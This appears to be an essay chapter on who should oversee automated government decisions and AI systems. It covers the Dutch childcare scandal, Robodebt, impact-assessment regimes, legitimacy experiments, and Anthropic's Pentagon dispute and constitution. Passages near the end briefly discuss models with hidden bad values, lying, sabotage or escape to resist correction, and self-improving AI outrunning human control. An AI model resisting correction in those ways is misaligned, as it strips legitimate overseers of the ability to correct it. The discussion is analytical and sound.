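In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people were involved throughout. From 2013 the tax authority scored applications for risk with software that learned from past cases, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials got no information about why a score was high. The software rated applicants without Dutch nationality as higher risk, and NL Times (2020) reported that the authority also treated dual nationality as suspicious.

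Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that between 2004 and 2019 the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over tiny mistakes, and that social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected families from their homes. Much of this harm came from the authority's policies rather than its software. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill could have to repay the whole year's allowance. Under the "80/20" approach, officials acted against whole groups of parents on the assumption that about 80% were cheating. In a group of 300 families, they would have expected to punish 60 innocent ones.

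The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) blamed all three branches of the state. Cabinet and parliament had passed a rigid law without a hardship clause, and the administration treated errors as fraud. For years the administrative courts applied the law even more harshly than its text required. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families, but the government treated their treatment as an isolated affair. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing, and in October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading. (The committee's remit did not include the risk profiles, so its report can't show how much harm they added.)

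| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Where people stood | Largely out of the loop when the system calculated debts | In the loop, reviewing the high scores and pursuing parents |
| Relation to the law | Broke the statute | Mostly applied the statute, harshly |
| Checks that failed | Legal warnings, Cabinet, Ombudsman, tribunals | Parliament, ministries, Ombudsman, courts |
| What ended the practice | A test case with legal aid | Press and parliamentary pressure, then a change by the highest administrative court |

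The Dutch and Australian cases raise problems for every simple remedy. Having a person in the loop did not protect Dutch parents. Obeying the legislature would have prevented Robodebt, but in the Netherlands the legislature had written much of the problem into law. Elections did not help quickly either. Australians re-elected the government in 2019, after more than two years of public criticism of Robodebt, and the Royal Commission began only after a change of government in 2022. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the prime minister's party came first in the election two months later. Voters were also deciding on many other issues.

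The evidence still supports relying on institutions over individual reviewers, because courts that could rule on the method eventually stopped it for everyone. In Australia, however, that took more than four years. A better design would have required a review of every similar debt once a tribunal found the method unlawful, so that the correction didn't depend on a single claimant finding a lawyer.

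### Do impact assessments and registers work?

The Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions and wanted governments to open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. Canada has required something similar since 2020. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results before it starts using an automated decision system. The department must also update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes.

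The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. At the top two, a human must make the final decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. This would lower a score of 58% to about 49% and move the system from the third level to the second, where software may decide alone. The reduction could be reasonable if the measures work, but the department that wants the system also fills in the questionnaire.

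Published assessments can help outsiders. A World Privacy Forum report describes an immigration lawyer who uses them to find out how algorithms affect clients' cases. Outsiders have more difficulty telling how many assessments are missing. In 2024, researchers at Western University, led by Joanna Redden, listed 303 automated tools that government agencies in Canada had used or tried, when departments had published only about 18 assessments. Many of the tools fell outside the directive, for instance because they played no part in decisions about members of the public. Late in 2025, the federal government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems, so auditors now have a list to check against the assessments.

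Britain's experience also suggests that a duty to publish achieves little by itself. The government made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had been published by January 2025.

The best evidence on compliance comes from New York City, which requires employers to publish an independent bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these audits at 391 employers, and they found them at 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its software plays too small a part in hiring to count, and outsiders can't easily check. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state comptroller's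 auditors later examined the city's enforcement and found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

The exemption has the same weakness as the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, because an employer can more easily claim that a human decides if it adds a token reviewer. A duty that applies whatever the human's role, like the one in Article 14 of the AI Act, avoids this weakness.

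Spatola adds that an assessment can confirm that a human may intervene without testing whether that person could spot a failure. In his research, people who had come to rely on direct answers from an AI later missed even obvious errors. Assessors could check for this by planting errors after several weeks of use. None of the Canadian, British or New York figures show whether publication led anyone to change or drop a harmful system, which matters more than the number of forms. Robodebt's averaging was public knowledge by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

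### The reassurance effect

Mentioning a human reviewer seems to make people more willing to accept AI, which gives governments another reason to do it. Naomi Aoki tested this in *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021), an online experiment in Japan about using AI to plan nursing care. People trusted the AI more when they were told humans would remain in the decision loop. The experiment measured trust in an AI that was only described to participants, so it could not show whether the human would improve the care plans.

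Later experiments measured perceived legitimacy directly. Starke and Lünich (2020) had 572 people judge different ways of making decisions in the European Union. Respondents tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. When politicians and AI decided together, respondents rated the process and its results about as highly as under the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide without AI, but they saw the existing arrangement as the most open to citizens.

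In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) gave people short descriptions of public decisions, varying the stakes, the oversight and the errors. Human oversight made decisions seem more legitimate even when they were likely to contain significant errors, and the effect was greatest for highly consequential decisions such as parole, policing and healthcare. This is the most worrying result because an agency could gain public acceptance by adding a reviewer who catches almost nothing. For example, Poland's job centres could truthfully have told people that a clerk approved every profile.

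In a companion study of decisions by companies, however, Martin and Waldman found that notices and impact assessments did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. An appeal process did help when the outcome was bad, but not enough to make up for using a factor such as race.

Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2012) had Swedish school classes make a collective decision by different procedures, and found that personal involvement did the most to make students see the decision as legitimate. A panel of 50 residents in a country of millions personally involves only a tiny share of the population, so the benefit may not extend to people outside the panel.

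These findings concern perceived legitimacy and don't settle whether anyone has the right to decide. Perception still matters, since people who distrust a fair benefits office may not apply. The danger is that human review reassures people regardless of how well it works. A useful next experiment would tell all participants that a human checks each decision, and tell only some of them that this person overrules the computer in 1% of cases and misses most of its errors. If those participants trusted the process less than the others did, publishing reviewers' test results would help people judge how much a human check should reassure them.

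### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

One experiment measured public opinion and then used it to change an AI model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. They chose the sample to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 per person.

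The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those supported across different opinion groups, and rewrote them as principles for training. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the rules Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, such as adapting to people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. Public input therefore doesn't have to make a system less capable. The models also reflected similar political views, but the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. However, the researchers had to make many choices in turning votes into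 training data, and a different team might have produced different rules from the same votes.

The exercise had little lasting effect. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The company was free to ignore the rest. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document written by its own staff, with comments from outside experts. The participants had only advised Anthropic, and they had no means of objecting when it changed the rules. The exercise also included only Americans, although Anthropic sells its models in many countries.

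### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's right to set rules for its models went before the courts in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, its main model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

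Each side gave a different reason why it should set the limits. For the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a more moderate, practical argument that the military can't be sure what it can rely on if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

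Anthropic argued that it knew its product and was free to choose its terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For instance, an official could lawfully collect many separate pieces of information about a person, and AI could combine them for millions of people at once.

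The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic wanted a place in the loop. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said that in December 2025 the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that the company had never sought to approve operations. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* recounts that the company had offered contract wording disclaiming any right to veto lawful military decisions.

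On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

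| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
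| Anthropic's power over Claude in use | It can't see, change or switch off a model the Pentagon has installed | It trains restrictions into Claude, and these have blocked government users' requests |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since one of them had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation saying they were "very close" to a deal. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

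The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes one of its concerns, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. This is partly an engineering concern, and a fair one, because a commander needs to know what a system will refuse to do. Testing could reduce it but can't cover every situation, and one government agency had already run into refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

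Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law, arguing that Congress had aimed it at deception by hostile actors. Under the majority's reading, she argued, any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable could count as a risk. CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, takes Henderson's side in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

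The appeals ruling may not be the last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the same court had reversed earlier rulings that had favoured the executive.

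Requiring a human in the loop could settle whether an operator has to approve each strike, but it would not have resolved this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about who was entitled to make that rule. The Pentagon has the stronger claim, because it answers to an elected president and to Congress, while Anthropic answers to its owners and board. Anthropic's knowledge of how a model fails makes its testimony valuable but doesn't give it authority over military policy.

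That claim is also limited, because "all lawful uses" is only as democratic as the law behind it. On mass surveillance, Anthropic complained that legislators had not yet considered what AI can do. Using AI to compile files on millions of citizens, like Poland's 20–60–20 split, is a decision for the legislature.

Refusing to sell is also different from vetoing. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who did not raise these concerns. If so, Anthropic's terms controlled only what Anthropic sold. They would have come much closer to a veto if no other company had a capable enough model, or if switching had taken years. The narrower version of the political reading reserves decisions about the purpose and main trade-offs of governing power for bodies answerable to the public. It therefore supports the Pentagon's right to find another supplier. It gives much less support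 to punishing the old one, because a government that can ruin companies for disagreeing publicly weakens the criticism that helps voters hold it to account.

### Whose oversight Anthropic's model should accept

The D.C. Circuit counted Claude's "constitution" among Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic uses this January 2026 document to train its general-access models, but it doesn't necessarily govern specialised ones, such as those Anthropic builds for national security. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, and safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it.

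The constitution also specifies whose oversight is appropriate. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build products with it, and users, and usually trusts them in that order. Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say on safety. Someone who steals the model is not a legitimate overseer, nor is an employee who bypasses those processes.

This is a clear example of the political reading in an engineering setting. The thief could retrain the model, watch its output and switch it off, which is excellent control in the technical sense. Anthropic still excludes the thief from those whose correction the model should accept, because a model told to accept correction from anyone able to give it would serve whoever captured it.

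Anthropic argues that it should hold this position because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and because a model that picked a different overseer for itself would be dangerous. It doesn't claim that the public has authorised it or that it is especially wise. Oversight by Anthropic is a sensible default, but a company's legal responsibility for its product is a weaker basis for authority than a public mandate.

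The document partly allows for this by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This resembles the argument that coups fail when soldiers and officials won't cooperate. Claude may decline openly, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape in order to resist correction. But the model has to judge what is illegitimate, and Anthropic trained that judgment. An outside body that could inspect the training and test the refusals would give the public a better reason to rely on those refusals than the company's word.

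### Britain's call for humans to keep control

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

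The principle is easy to support because it doesn't identify the humans. Hegseth and Amodei could both endorse it. So could a dictator who personally approves every arrest, and so could the governments that resisted binding rules at the weapons talks in Geneva.

The principle is more useful against the danger Burnham described. If AI systems designed their successors faster than anyone could examine them, no person or institution could intervene in time, and arguing about who had the right to intervene would be pointless. Every view of adequate control, including the political ones, requires keeping the technical ability to stop AI systems.

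Disclosure and independent checks could take the compact beyond that minimum, depending on who does the checking and what happens after a bad result. An inspector who can only publish a report might not stop harm, just as the Ombudsmen's investigations in Australia and the Netherlands did not. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September. The British government would then be negotiating limits abroad before Parliament had voted on them, and many countries outside the G20 would be represented only indirectly, if at all.
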